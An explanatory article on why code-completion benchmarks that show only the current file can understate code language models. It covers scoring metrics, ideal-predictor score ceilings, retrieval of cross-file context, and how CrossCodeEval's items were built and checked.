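# Why code-completion benchmarks that show only the current file can underestimate code language models

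## What does a code-completion benchmark measure, and what does "in-file context" leave out?

Code completion is a feature in programming editors that suggests what a programmer is about to type, from the rest of a name to several lines. The suggestions now usually come from a code language model, which is trained on source code and can continue or fill in a program. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. For many items, researchers delete a line or part of one from a finished file of real software, give the model the rest, and compare its output with the deleted text.

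Software projects seldom consist of one file. A project's files make up a repository, and they usually import and call one another, but many widely used benchmarks show the model only the file with the gap in it. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CrossCodeEval*, argued that such tests "underestimate code LMs' capacity" (LMs are language models). Later researchers have measured this effect, qualified it, and found other biases that inflate scores.

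### How a model completes a line

The cursor is the place where text is missing, and the prompt is the text the model receives. *CARET* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a test item as four things: the code before the cursor in the current file, the code after it, the remaining files of the repository, and the reference, which is the code the developer wrote at the cursor.

The model processes text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a name or a bracket. From the prompt it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software appends one of them (in the simplest setting, the most probable) and repeats the step with the longer text. In CrossCodeEval, Ding and colleagues allow up to 50 tokens and cut the output at the end of the first complete statement. Their average Python item has a prompt of about 91 lines and a reference completion of about 13 tokens, or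 one short line.

The model does not look anything up during this procedure. If the right answer depends on a fact outside the prompt, the model can only guess from patterns in its training data. For a new or private project, the training data will not contain that fact.

Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a real case. A developer is writing a test for a class named `CaseConverter`, which belongs to the same repository. (A class groups data with functions, which are called its methods.) The test file imports the class, so the prompt includes its name but none of its methods. The name of the unfinished test function suggests that it tests something called `convert_camel_to_snake`, so CodeGen-2B-mono, a Python model with about two billion parameters, completes the call with that name. That method doesn't exist; the real one is `camel_to_snake`, which is defined in another file.

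It was a sensible guess. A human programmer who had never opened the other file might well have typed the same thing.

### Why one file depends on others

Programmers split projects into files so they can write code once and use it in many places. A file that needs a class from elsewhere begins with an import statement, which makes the class available under its name. The import line does not list the class's methods, the arguments they take, or what they return. The editor or the programmer has to find those details in the file that defines the class.

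In-file context can leave out more than method names. *Better Call Grep* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists class definitions, utility interfaces and global constants among the things that frequently lie outside the file being edited. In its example from a poker program, a developer working in `holdem_round.py` wants to draw a card from `self.deck`, but the `Deck` class is in `deck.py`, and a correct call to its `draw()` method depends on what that file contains.

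A model can also call the right function with the wrong arguments. A function's signature, the first line of its definition, gives its name and the arguments it takes. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows a model calling an interface to COLMAP, 3D-reconstruction software, with plausible but incorrect arguments. When the prompt includes the signature from elsewhere in the repository, the model completes the call correctly. *CoCoMIC* (Ding, Wang and colleagues) reports invented class methods and calls with unexpected arguments from models that receive only the current file.

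### What counts as in-file context

In-file context is the part of the current file that the model receives. Cross-file context is code added to the prompt from other files in the repository. Researchers include different parts of the current file as in-file context, and this affects what an "in-file" score means.

An in-file prompt can leave out much of the file itself. Some tests supply only the code before the cursor, while others also supply the code after it, a setup called fill-in-the-middle. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) uses both sides of the cursor for its in-file baseline. *RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) supplies only the import statements and at most 30 lines before the cursor.

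The code after the cursor can matter a lot. In one CrossCodeEval item, the correct line is `get_by_id(order1.id)`, but a model's most frequent answer was `get_by_id(1)`. The lines below the cursor mention `order1.id`. In the CARET experiments, Wang and colleagues left the code after the cursor out of the prompt, then used it to choose among the model's candidate answers, preferring the one that made that code most probable. On the line-completion part of RepoEval, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built from Python repositories, this raised the share of exactly correct lines from 27.62% to 32.25% without code from any other file. Some of that gain comes from drawing several candidates. But on RepoEval's function-call items, a majority vote among the candidates did slightly worse than a single answer (24.60% against 25.33%), while choosing by the following code did better (27.66%). So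 a low score from a prompt that ends at the cursor need not be due to missing code from other files.

### Scoring a completion

`CaseConverter` is a convenient case for the four common measures, because they disagree about how wrong the model was.

Exact match is the share of completions identical to the reference. A single item scores 1 or 0, and this one scores 0.

Edit similarity gives partial credit. It starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. As Zhang and colleagues define it:

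edit similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer string)

The invented name has 22 characters and the real one has 14. Deleting the eight characters of `convert_` from the invented name gives the real one, so their edit similarity is 1 − 8/22, or about 64%. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for models of code, justifies this measure by the effort a developer needs to correct the suggestion. Deleting eight characters takes little effort, but only if the developer already knows the right name.

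Identifier match compares only the names (functions, classes, variables) in the model's completion and the reference, ignoring brackets, operators and literal values. Ding and colleagues report two scores, an exact match of the names and F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's names that occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's names that the model produced. `convert_camel_to_snake` and `camel_to_snake` are different names, so both scores are 0 for this pair.

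If the model and the developer had both written `(text)` after the method name, the edit distance would still be eight, but the longer string would have 28 characters, so edit similarity would rise to about 71%. Identifier F1 would rise from 0 to 50%, because each side would have two names and they would share one, but the call would still be broken. When a benchmark reports edit similarities in the fifties and sixties next to exact matches below ten percent, a fair part of the similarity score can come from the routine portions of a line.

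Pass rate is the share of completions with which the project's tests, or tests written for the task, succeed. Here the completed test calls a method that does not exist, Python stops with an error, and the item fails. Pass rate comes closest to what a programmer cares about, since it accepts any code that works. `get_by_id(1)` scores 0 on exact match, yet it would behave correctly if the first order's number happened to be 1. (Whether one would want that line in a program is another matter.)

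Benchmarks built from whole repositories, such as *RepoBench*, often still score completions by text similarity, mostly because running the code takes a lot of work. *Green AI* (2026), a study of the energy used by code completion, ran the tests for small self-contained problems but scored RepoBench by similarity, because running its code would have meant resolving every project's dependencies and building complete systems. Zhang and colleagues did run unit tests for RepoEval's function bodies, but they had to pick a separate set of smaller, easily installed repositories, which left them with 373 items, compared with 1,600 each for lines and function calls.

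How much a text comparison misses depends on the length of the answer. *Excision Score* (2025) checked text measures against test results on two code-editing datasets and found that exact match correlated only weakly with passing. Edits to a longer piece of code can take many correct forms, but a single statement has far fewer, so Wang and colleagues, in the CARET paper, regard one reference line as a reasonable stand-in for correctness. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) defends identifier overlap on similar grounds, because a developer filling in one line of an existing file has to refer to things that exist in the project, and the names are therefore a good sign of whether the line refers to the right ones. Both arguments seem sound for `CaseConverter`, where only one name is correct, but they are weaker where the missing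 text is a log message or an arbitrary number.

### The older tests and where their scores stand

HumanEval, which OpenAI released with its Codex model in 2021, has 164 hand-written Python problems. Each gives the model a function signature and a docstring that briefly describes in plain language what the function should do, and hidden tests check whether the completed function is correct. MBPP, which Google released the same year, has 974 short, beginner-level programming tasks, each with a description, a reference solution and three automated tests, according to *daVinci-LLM* (2026).

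The usual score on HumanEval is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the standard estimate. If n attempts at a problem include c correct ones, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong, and the benchmark score averages the result over the problems. With three correct attempts out of ten, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%, so scores with different values of k are not comparable.

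Neither test is useful any longer for measuring the best models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that frontier models score at least 95% on each and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the datasets.

CodeXGLUE's line-completion task is closer to what an editor does. The model receives the preceding code of a real Python or Java file and has to finish the line, and is scored on exact match and edit similarity. *UniXcoder* (2022) reported 43.12% exact match on the Python files and 32.90% on the Java files for its model, which was slightly ahead of its competitors but predates today's large models. *Is Next Token Prediction Sufficient for GPT?* (2024) reported about 83% for Code Llama 7B on both sets, but on the easier companion task of predicting one token at a time. Neither figure is much of a guide to how well a current model would complete whole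 lines.

Critics tend to group HumanEval, MBPP and CodeXGLUE together as single-file benchmarks, which is accurate, but only CodeXGLUE leaves out context that existed in the original code. HumanEval and MBPP problems have no other files, so missing context can't explain a model's failures, and its successes aren't evidence that it can work in a repository. CodeXGLUE took its lines from real projects and left out the rest of each project, so a wrong answer may come from a weak model or from a missing definition, and the score alone can't separate the two.

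### Adding code from other files

The usual remedy is retrieval, which automatically selects snippets from other files and adds them to the prompt. The software cuts the repository into chunks, either at natural boundaries such as functions or with a sliding window, for instance one that covers 20 lines and moves forward 10 at a time. It then ranks the chunks by their similarity to a query made of the last few lines before the cursor. Some ranking methods compare shared words. The Jaccard index divides the number of distinct tokens that the query and the chunk have in common by the number that occur in either, while BM25, a formula from text search, also gives rare words more weight and corrects for length. Other methods use an embedding model, which turns each piece of code into a list of numbers so that pieces with related meanings get similar lists. These methods can match code that shares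 few words. The best-ranked chunks go in front of the in-file context, and the model completes the line. Ding and colleagues used ten-line chunks, a ten-line query and BM25, and prepended the top five chunks as comments, up to 512 tokens. For the unfinished test, this search found the definition of `CaseConverter` in a utilities file, and with the class in its prompt, the same CodeGen model wrote `camel_to_snake`. The published illustration leaves out the irrelevant lines retrieved with the definition, which a model has to handle in practice.

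## Why can hiding the other files make a capable model look weak?

In the `CaseConverter` case, the same model wrote a wrong method name and then the right one, and only the prompt had changed. Ding and colleagues give a second example from `doccano_mini`, a project that lets users mark entities such as names in a text. The unfinished file imports the class `EntitySessionStorage` from another file and uses it to create an object called `self.entity_repository`. Near the end of a method, the program has to save the entities the user has just marked. The last line begins `self.entity_repository.` and the model must finish it.

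With only the current file in its prompt, the model wrote `save(entities)`, but `EntitySessionStorage` has no such method. When retrieval added the part of `entity.py` that defines `store_by_text`, a method that takes a text and a list of entities, the model wrote the same line as the developer, `store_by_text(text, entities)`. Ding and colleagues conclude from this example that showing only the current file can underestimate a model's capacity, but one line can't establish that for a score over thousands of lines.

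### Three causes of a wrong line

A model can get a completion wrong because the prompt lacked the information it needed, because it didn't use information the prompt contained, or because it couldn't have written the line with any prompt (the line might need an algorithm it can't work out). An in-file benchmark gives all three failures the same score of zero.

On the `doccano_mini` line, the model lacked one clue and missed another that it had. The name `store_by_text` appears nowhere in the current file, so no one reading only that file could be sure of it. But a few lines above the cursor, the file calls `self.entity_repository.find_by_text(text)`, which suggests that the repository stores entities by their text. A careful programmer would infer that saving them also requires the text, which the model's `save(entities)` leaves out.

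A model can also fail an item for more than one reason. If the prompt lacks a definition that the model couldn't have used anyway, adding the definition leaves the answer wrong, and the experiment shows no gain even though information was missing. A measured gain therefore reflects only the items where missing information was the sole remaining obstacle and the search found it.

It is hard to tell how much of a low score comes from missing context and how much from the model's own limits. Wang and colleagues, in the CARET paper, call missing context, "rather than limited model capacity", the dominant failure mode. On the Python part of CrossCodeEval, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B completed 6.12% of lines exactly when given only the current file and 33.47% when the prompt also included two kinds of retrieved code. A model from the same family with five times as many parameters reached only 9.46% from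 the file alone, so on these items extra context helped far more than extra size. Still, the retrieved code repaired only about 29% of the small model's failures. The rest could have occurred because the search missed the definition or because the model didn't or couldn't use it. The scores don't separate these causes, so they don't establish that missing context is dominant.

Researchers in question answering have the same problem and a partial solution. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label question-context pairs as sufficient or not, and it was 93% accurate on 115 pairs labeled by humans. They could then sort wrong answers by whether the model had been given the information it needed.

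Larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well when the context was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller ones, such as Mistral 3 and Gemma 2, often failed even with sufficient context. The leading models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, so missing information does not guarantee failure. Some of those correct answers come from what the model learned in training, which can also happen with code.

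### The best score any predictor can reach

Let x be the in-file context, z the contents of the other files, and y the line that the developer wrote. Imagine collecting every place where the in-file context is exactly x. The developers there will not all have written the same line, and p(y|x) is the share who wrote y. (Long contexts hardly ever recur exactly, so this is an idealisation.) A predictor that receives x must commit to one line, and its chance of an exact match is that line's share. It does best by picking the commonest line, so the highest exact match that any predictor can reach from the file alone is

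E[max over y of p(y|x)]

where E is the average over all the contexts in the benchmark. Statisticians call this ideal predictor the Bayes classifier, and *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments* (2011) gives the matching formula for its error at x, which is 1 minus the largest p(y|x). If the predictor also receives the other files, the ceiling becomes

E[max over y of p(y|x,z)]

The second ceiling is never below the first. The proof takes two lines:

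1. For any line y, p(y|x) = E[p(y|x,z) | x] ≤ E[max over y′ of p(y′|x,z) | x].
2. The right-hand side does not depend on y, so the bound also holds for the y with the largest p(y|x), and averaging over x gives the result.

The equality in line 1 holds because a line's overall share is the average of its shares in the projects where x occurs. The inequality holds because, within each project, no line has a larger share than the most common one. Intuitively, a predictor that receives both x and z can always ignore z, so adding z can't lower the best achievable score.

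Suppose four method names would fit the end of the `doccano_mini` line equally well: `save`, `add`, `update` and `store_by_text`. Each has a 25% probability, so no model can average more than 25% accuracy on items like this one. Adding the class definition to the prompt shows that only one of the four names exists. That name's probability rises to nearly 100%, and so does the highest average accuracy a model can reach. The probability isn't quite 100% because the developer might have written something else, such as a call to a different method that also does the job.

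A low ceiling on scores also hides differences between models. An excellent model and a mediocre one might both score about 25% on such items without the definition, but 95% and 50% with it. The CrossCodeEval results for C# are weak evidence of this. GPT-3.5-turbo led CodeGen-16.1B in exact match by less than two percentage points with the current file alone, and by more than six with retrieved code.

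The two ceilings are equal when the other files never change the best guess, as with the increment of a loop counter, which the current file already settles. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) proves the inequality for any loss function, meaning any rule that fixes how bad each wrong answer is, so it covers edit similarity as well as exact match. The paper links the inequality to the principle of total evidence, an older idea from the theory of rational choice. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) recounts that L. J. Savage and I. J. Good each showed that free information never has negative expected utility for someone who updates their beliefs by conditioning on what they learn for certain.

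An experiment on real code comes close to the four-names case. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, searched the histories of five Python libraries for helper functions whose signatures had changed, and kept 17. They asked two models to complete a short wrapper around each function. Without any code from other files, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and gpt-4.1-mini each completed only one wrapper correctly. Both got the same one, a call to `Session.get` in the popular `requests` library, which they had probably learned in training. With the function's current signature in the prompt, Qwen completed all 17 correctly and gpt-4.1-mini completed 15.

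Qwen's perfect score is partly due to task selection, because Weng and colleagues kept only tasks that Qwen had solved with the signature in an earlier check. Before that filter, it solved 18 of 19 tasks, so the filter matters little. They also judged answers by matching the text of the call, without running the code. The experiment shows how much a single missing signature can lower the score of a model that can otherwise do the task, but not how often real programming depends on one, since every task in it did.

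### How the mix of items sets the size of the shortfall

In an ordinary file some lines need other files and some don't. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* draws the same distinction, between completions that a model can infer from the current file and those for which that file is insufficient. Four quantities then determine the scores:

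- q is the share of items that need other files.
- a is the model's accuracy on the items that don't need them.
- g is its accuracy on the items that do, when it has to guess from the current file.
- u is its accuracy on those same items once the other files' code is in the prompt.

The two scores are

in-file score = (1 − q)a + q·g

score with other files = (1 − q)a + q·u

and the in-file score falls short by q(u − g). The following table uses invented numbers: a = 70%, g = 10% and u = 60%. The model is the same in every row, and only the mix of items changes.

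| Share of items that need other files (q) | In-file score | Score with other files | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 69% | 5 points |
| 30% | 52% | 67% | 15 points |
| 50% | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| 90% | 16% | 61% | 45 points |

As q grows, the in-file score drops from 64% to 16%, while the score with other files drops only from 69% to 61%. Someone who compared one model's in-file scores on two benchmarks, without knowing q for either, could easily think they came from two very different models.

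HumanEval is at one end of this range because its problems have no other files, so q is zero and there is no shortfall. CrossCodeEval is close to the other end, because Ding and colleagues chose lines that use names from elsewhere in the project. Six of them read a sample of 150 Python and Java items, with two people reading each item. In about 88% of their judgements, the reader could not predict the line from the current file, and in only about 2% could the reader predict it with confidence. An in-file score on CrossCodeEval therefore mostly measures g, the rate of successful guessing, and depends very little on a. We can't estimate q for a developer's everyday work from a benchmark whose lines were chosen for being hard to guess.

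### A score and a capability

An in-file score, such as the 16% in the table, accurately measures how well a model completes code when it sees only the current file. This is a narrow measure, but it reflects what some users experience. If an editor's completion tool sends only the current file to the model, the user will get `save(entities)` and have to fix it.

The objection is right that the error lies in the wider claim people draw from the score. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance, how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, from competence, its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They use "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every failure on a test as a lack of the competence the test is meant to measure. A missing enabler, which is a subsystem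 or context that the test subject relies on but does not receive, can cause such failures. A class definition in another file fits that description well.

Researchers found that people outperformed language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback beforehand, and the models had received nothing. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better. In-file benchmarks for code contain a similar mismatch, because the reference comes from a developer who could open every file in the project, while the model sees only the current one.

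A model's defenders can always explain a failure by suggesting another missing enabler. Researchers can test the explanation by supplying that enabler, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the same model now succeeds. Ding and colleagues did this for `store_by_text`, and Weng and colleagues did it for their 17 functions, so the claim about capability has direct support in these cases. When nobody has retested an item with more context, the in-file failure remains unexplained.

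A model may succeed with added context because the added code nearly contains the answer. In another CrossCodeEval example, the cursor follows `llp.`, the short name for an imported library, and the developer's completion is `Transformer(self.ctx))`. Given only the current file, the model wrote a call to `Categorical`. Retrieval then found a similar method in another file, containing `llp.Transformer(self.context)`, and the model gave the right answer, which required copying the call and changing one variable name. Software projects contain a lot of repeated code, so this skill is useful in a completion tool, but it is narrower than understanding the library. In the claim that these benchmarks underestimate a model's capacity, "capacity" should therefore mean the ability to complete a line when the relevant code is available.

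A benchmark can also overestimate a model. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a student who cheats performs well without competence. A model whose training data included the repository could write `store_by_text` from the current file alone, and its in-file score would overstate what it can do in a project that is new to it. Ding and colleagues excluded repositories that overlap with a large public training set, but they warn that they can't rule out memorisation in every model.

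### Real models are not ideal predictors

The inequality relies on a predictor that can ignore whatever doesn't help. A trained language model can't do this, because every token in the prompt enters the computation, and irrelevant code can shift the probabilities toward a wrong line.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) examines how much of the guarantee still holds for limited predictors. It compares how well the best member of a family of predictors, such as all the models of a certain kind, can do with and without some extra input. The extra input cannot make the best member do worse if the family has optional ignorance, which means that for any prediction a member can make, the family also contains a member that makes that prediction whatever the input is. A single trained model is a family of one and generally lacks this property.

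Information can be present but unusable. An encrypted message may contain its sender's plans, and a reader with unlimited computing power could recover them, but to any realistic reader the message is noise. Code from other files is seldom that hard to interpret, but a model that can't follow a long chain of definitions is in a somewhat similar position.

This gap between theory and practice is older than language models. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012), a paper on diagnosing the sheep disease scrapie, notes that an additional feature can't raise the ideal classifier's error, yet the measured error rose once the number of features passed a certain point.

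In code completion, the clearest sign of the problem is an average that falls. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B dropped from 31.25% to 27.00% on the line-completion part of RepoEval when its prompt combined two kinds of retrieved code. An ideal predictor could not lose ground this way, as long as its prompt still contained the whole in-file context. (If the added code pushes some of that context out, the inequality does not apply, because the longer prompt no longer includes everything in the shorter one.)

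The inequality concerns averages, so individual answers can still get worse. With the current file alone, StarCoder completed 235 Python lines in CrossCodeEval exactly. Adding retrieved code made 192 of those wrong and 376 others right. Many of the 235 were probably lucky guesses, given how Ding and colleagues chose the lines, and any change to the prompt can turn a lucky guess into a wrong answer.

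Lower accuracy on the lines that don't need other files matters most when q is small. The mixture formula assumed that this accuracy, a, stays the same when the prompt grows. If the added code lowered a by six points in the first row of the table, the score with other files would be 63.6%, just under the in-file score of 64%. The model would still be far better on the lines that need other files than its in-file score suggests, but the benchmark average would fall slightly.

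Misleading context can be worse than irrelevant context. When Weng and colleagues replaced each current signature with the version from before the change, Qwen called the outdated form in 15 of the 17 tasks and gpt-4.1-mini did so in 13. Qwen completed none of the tasks correctly, and gpt-4.1-mini completed one. An outdated signature still counts as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition, which requires the context to support a plausible answer but not to be true.

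Despite this objection, a weaker form of the underestimation claim still holds if the same model does better with some other prompt fixed in advance. The in-file prompt is one of the candidates, so the best score over all candidate prompts can't be lower than the in-file score, whether or not the model is ideal. How much higher it is has to be measured.

Fixing the prompt in advance matters because choosing with knowledge of the answers produces scores that no tool can reach. Wang and colleagues drew ten candidate completions per item from DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on CrossCodeEval. Counting an item as solved if any of the ten was right gives 44.73%, but their method, which has to pick one without knowing the answer, reached 33.99%. The same caution applies to retrieval with reference, in which Ding and colleagues include the correct line in the search query to estimate how much better retrieval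 could help. They point out that nobody could do this in practice, because the developer has not yet written that line.

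## How are tests built so that other files are needed?

Researchers had begun to test models on whole repositories before CrossCodeEval. *Repository-Level Prompt Generation for Large Language Models of Code* (Shrivastava, Larochelle and Tarlow, 2022) describes 63 rules for what to add to a prompt, such as the method names in an imported file, and a small classifier trained to pick a rule for each gap. The method was tested on single lines from 47 Java projects in the Google Code archive. Later that year Ding and colleagues built CoCoMIC, which follows a file's import statements through a map of the project and gives the model a compressed form of the code it finds. Their test had 6,888 gaps in Python files, each in a statement that calls code defined in the same project. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues published RepoCoder, which searches the repository more than once. It searches first with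 the unfinished code, then adds the model's first attempt to the query, which may be wrong but often resembles the right line. Their benchmark, RepoEval, uses Python repositories created in 2022 and removes random lines, calls to the project's own functions, or whole function bodies.

These tests differ in how often the missing text needs another file. Shrivastava and colleagues cut lines in the middle, using any line that wasn't blank or a comment. OpenAI's Codex completed 58.73% of them exactly when given only the code before the gap. It reached 79.63% with the best rule for adding code to the prompt, chosen for each gap in hindsight. But some of the rules add more of the current file, and the best single rule was to add the lines after the gap, so the whole gain can't be attributed to other files.

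Even when a test uses only statements that call project code, the current file often contains most of the names needed to complete them. In the CoCoMIC test, the code before the gap contained about 75% of the names in the correct answers, and adding the retrieved code raised that to about 96%. Other files can still be necessary, because one missing name is enough to make a completion wrong.

Ding and colleagues point out that RepoEval draws on a small number of repositories, mainly research software, and that some of them overlap with The Stack, a public collection of source code. Liu and colleagues add that StarCoder, one of the main open models of 2023, had RepoEval's repositories in its training data, so it may have memorized them.

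### Collecting repositories that the models had not seen

Ding and colleagues built CrossCodeEval from GitHub repositories created between 5 March and 15 June 2023, which they collected on 1 September. Models released before mid-2023 could hardly have trained on these repositories. The team excluded forks (copies of existing projects) and required a permissive licence, at least three stars (users' marks of approval), between 10 and 50 source files, and a compressed size under one megabyte. They also dropped any repository with a file that exactly matched one in The Stack.

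The date rule is the main safeguard against testing models on code from their training data. The comparison with The Stack catches old code uploaded to a new repository, but it would miss a copied file with one changed character. Both precautions apply only to models of that period. The repositories and test items have been public for years, and models trained since then may have been trained on both, which is why Ding and colleagues advise developers to exclude the benchmark from future training data.

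The result was 9,928 items from 1,002 repositories in four languages:

| Language | Repositories | Files | Items | Average lines in prompt | Average tokens in reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 471 | 1,368 | 2,665 | 91 | 13.2 |
| Java | 239 | 745 | 2,139 | 107 | 14.5 |
| TypeScript | 193 | 779 | 3,356 | 117 | 17.4 |
| C# | 99 | 642 | 1,768 | 71 | 12.5 |

The item counts are a misleading measure of how varied each part is. Python has about six items per repository, while TypeScript and C# have 17 or 18, so a single project with odd naming habits has more effect on the results in those two languages.

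Later papers don't always use every item. *SynthCoder* (2025) reports results on all 9,928 CrossCodeEval items, but Wang and colleagues' CARET paper uses 2,124 of the Python items, along with 687 of RepoEval's 1,600 function-call items. Two papers that report a score on "CrossCodeEval Python" may therefore have tested somewhat different sets.

### Using compilers to find the lines

It would take people a long time to read thousands of files and mark the lines that depend on other files. Ding and colleagues used static analysis instead, meaning that a program inspects source code without running it. Their trick is to hide the other files from a checking tool and record what it can no longer find. For the test file that imports `CaseConverter`, it works like this:

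1. A script finds the import statements that refer to the same project. Here one of them imports `CaseConverter`.
2. The script replaces that import with an empty class, also named `CaseConverter`, which has no methods.
3. Pylint, a tool that looks for errors in Python code, checks the altered file and reports that the class `CaseConverter` has no member `camel_to_snake`.
4. The script takes the position of the error back to the original file. The name at that position is one that only another file can explain.

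If the script deleted the import instead of using an empty class, the tool would flag the name `CaseConverter`, which the model can read in the import line. With the empty class, the tool flags the method, which the current file does not define.

Ding and colleagues adapted the procedure to each language. For Java, they compiled the file before and after the change and kept only the new errors. For C#, they emptied a class where it is defined, compiled the whole project and recorded which lines failed to compile. For TypeScript, they made two separate changes, one that removed the import and one that also put an empty class in its place, and used the errors from both.

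These differences affect which lines can become test items, so the benchmark's four language sections don't test quite the same thing. For Python, the benchmark collects only the error for a missing member. A direct call to an imported function, such as `load_config(path)`, should not produce that error, even if its arguments would be impossible to guess. In TypeScript the same call would be listed, because removing the import leaves the function's name unknown.

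A file often calls the same method several times, and after the first call a model can copy the name from the lines above. Ding and colleagues therefore keep only the first occurrence of each undefined name. They check whether the method's name has appeared before, not whether its class has. They kept the `doccano_mini` item because `store_by_text` had not appeared before, even though the file had already called `find_by_text` on the same object.

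The last step is to place the cursor. The script picks a random token on the same line, before the name that the checker reported. Everything before the cursor is the prompt, and the rest of the statement is the reference. In the `Transformer` item, the cursor could have landed a few tokens earlier, and the model would have had to write `llp.` as well. An earlier cursor requires the model to get more text exactly right, including text it could predict from the current file alone. A Python statement usually ends with its line, but in the other three languages the reference runs to the next semicolon or brace, so it averages 1.7 lines in TypeScript and C# and one line in Python.

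### Removing items that the current file gives away

A checker can show that a name is undefined in the current file, but not that the name is hard to guess. For example, it would report the same error for a method called `close` on a file-like object as for `store_by_text`. Ding and colleagues therefore apply a series of filters to the search results.

The simplest rules concern length. Besides the imports, the prompt must have at least 10 lines for Python, 20 for Java, 30 for TypeScript and 5 for C#, and the reference must have between 3 and 30 tokens. Ding and colleagues also drop items whose reference appears word for word in another file of the repository, and items with duplicate references. Together these rules removed 15–20% of the items. Because of the word-for-word rule, a search can't find the exact answer in another file, although it may still find something very close, as the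 `Transformer` item shows.

For the remaining filter, Ding and colleagues gave each prompt, without code from other files, to StarCoderBase-1B, a small model with about one billion parameters, and deleted every item it completed exactly. This removed less than 10% of the items. They reasoned that if a weak model can write the line from the current file alone, the file must contain strong clues, perhaps in a comment or function name. The filter also removes items the model had memorised.

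Scores on CrossCodeEval from the current file alone are low partly because the benchmark's designers removed items that StarCoderBase-1B could complete that way. That model therefore scores almost zero from the current file (0.19% on Python), and models that resemble it probably lose some of their easy items too.

### Checking the items by hand

For the human check mentioned earlier, Ding and colleagues drew 100 Python and 50 Java items at random. Both readers of an item answered three questions:

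- Does the reference contain a name that requires looking at the other file? The answer was yes in 99% of judgements for Python and 100% for Java.
- Could you predict the reference from the current file alone? Besides the 88% who could not and the 2% who could, roughly one answer in ten was that the reader might come close without matching it exactly. The proportions were nearly the same in both languages.
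- Should the item be removed from the benchmark? The answer was yes in 2.5% of judgements for Python and 7% for Java.

The answers to the opening question are good evidence that the empty-class method works, at least in these two languages. Nobody checked the TypeScript or C# items by hand, and those languages have the most items per repository.

The evidence on predictability is weaker than the readers' agreement rates suggest. The two readers of an item gave the same answer in 89% of Python cases and 84% of Java cases. But when nearly every answer is "no", people often agree by chance. Two readers answering at random, in the proportions that Ding and colleagues report, would agree about 79% of the time on Python and 78% on Java. The readers agreed that most lines are unpredictable, but they were much less consistent about which lines are the exceptions. They had also designed the benchmark,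 so they knew what it was for.

The items in Ding and colleagues' benchmark nearly always require other files, but StarCoder completed 235 of the Python lines (8.82%) correctly from the current file alone. Ding and colleagues' claim that the items "strictly" require other files is therefore slightly too strong, as is *SynthCoder*'s description of them as solvable only with external context.

There is a further gap in the human check. None of the questions was whether a reader could predict the line *after* seeing the other files. Many of the items that readers wanted to remove contain long pieces of literal text, as in this Java line:

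`Chat.sendClientSystemMessage("Available scripts:");`

A model could find the method's name in the class definition in another file, but no definition would show that the programmer chose the words "Available scripts:". Such an item passes every test of needing other files, but no model should be expected to complete it exactly, even with those files. In the notation for the best achievable score, the check is evidence that p(y|x) is low for most items, but it doesn't estimate how high p(y|x,z) can go. So a better model couldn't close all of the gap between current scores and 100% on this benchmark. Ding and colleagues planned to filter out items with long strings in a later revision.

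### Three prompts for every item

Ding and colleagues ran each model on the same items with three kinds of prompt, so differences in a model's score come from the prompt.

The in-file prompt contains only the code before the cursor. The dataset also includes the lines after the cursor so that other researchers can test fill-in-the-middle completion, but the original experiments did not use those lines.

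The retrieval prompt adds the top five ten-line chunks, up to 512 tokens. This limit is sensible because Python prompts in the benchmark average about ten tokens per line, so five chunks come to roughly 500 tokens. For most items, the added code also does not push out any of the current file. CodeGen has the shortest input limit of the models, at 2,048 tokens. Subtracting 512 for retrieved code and 50 for the answer leaves 1,486, and the average Python prompt has 939.

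One detail of the retrieval is easy to miss. The query is the ten lines before the cursor, so the best match is a passage that resembles what the programmer has already written, and the useful part is whatever comes next. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a menu program for a bank. The programmer has just written the code that reads the amount of a deposit, and the missing line must record the transaction. Another file contains a near-copy of the menu, and its lines 5 to 14 are the best match for the query. The prompt receives the lines that follow, starting at line 15, which reads `SCF.Transaction(mydb, acc_no, amount)`. That is exactly the missing line. (It can't be a typical test item, since the filters remove any reference that appears word for word in another file.)

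For retrieval with reference, Ding and colleagues add the reference (the correct completion) to the end of the code before the cursor and search with the last ten lines of the combined text. The search looks for passages that resemble the correct completion, so they put the matching chunk straight into the prompt without shifting forward.

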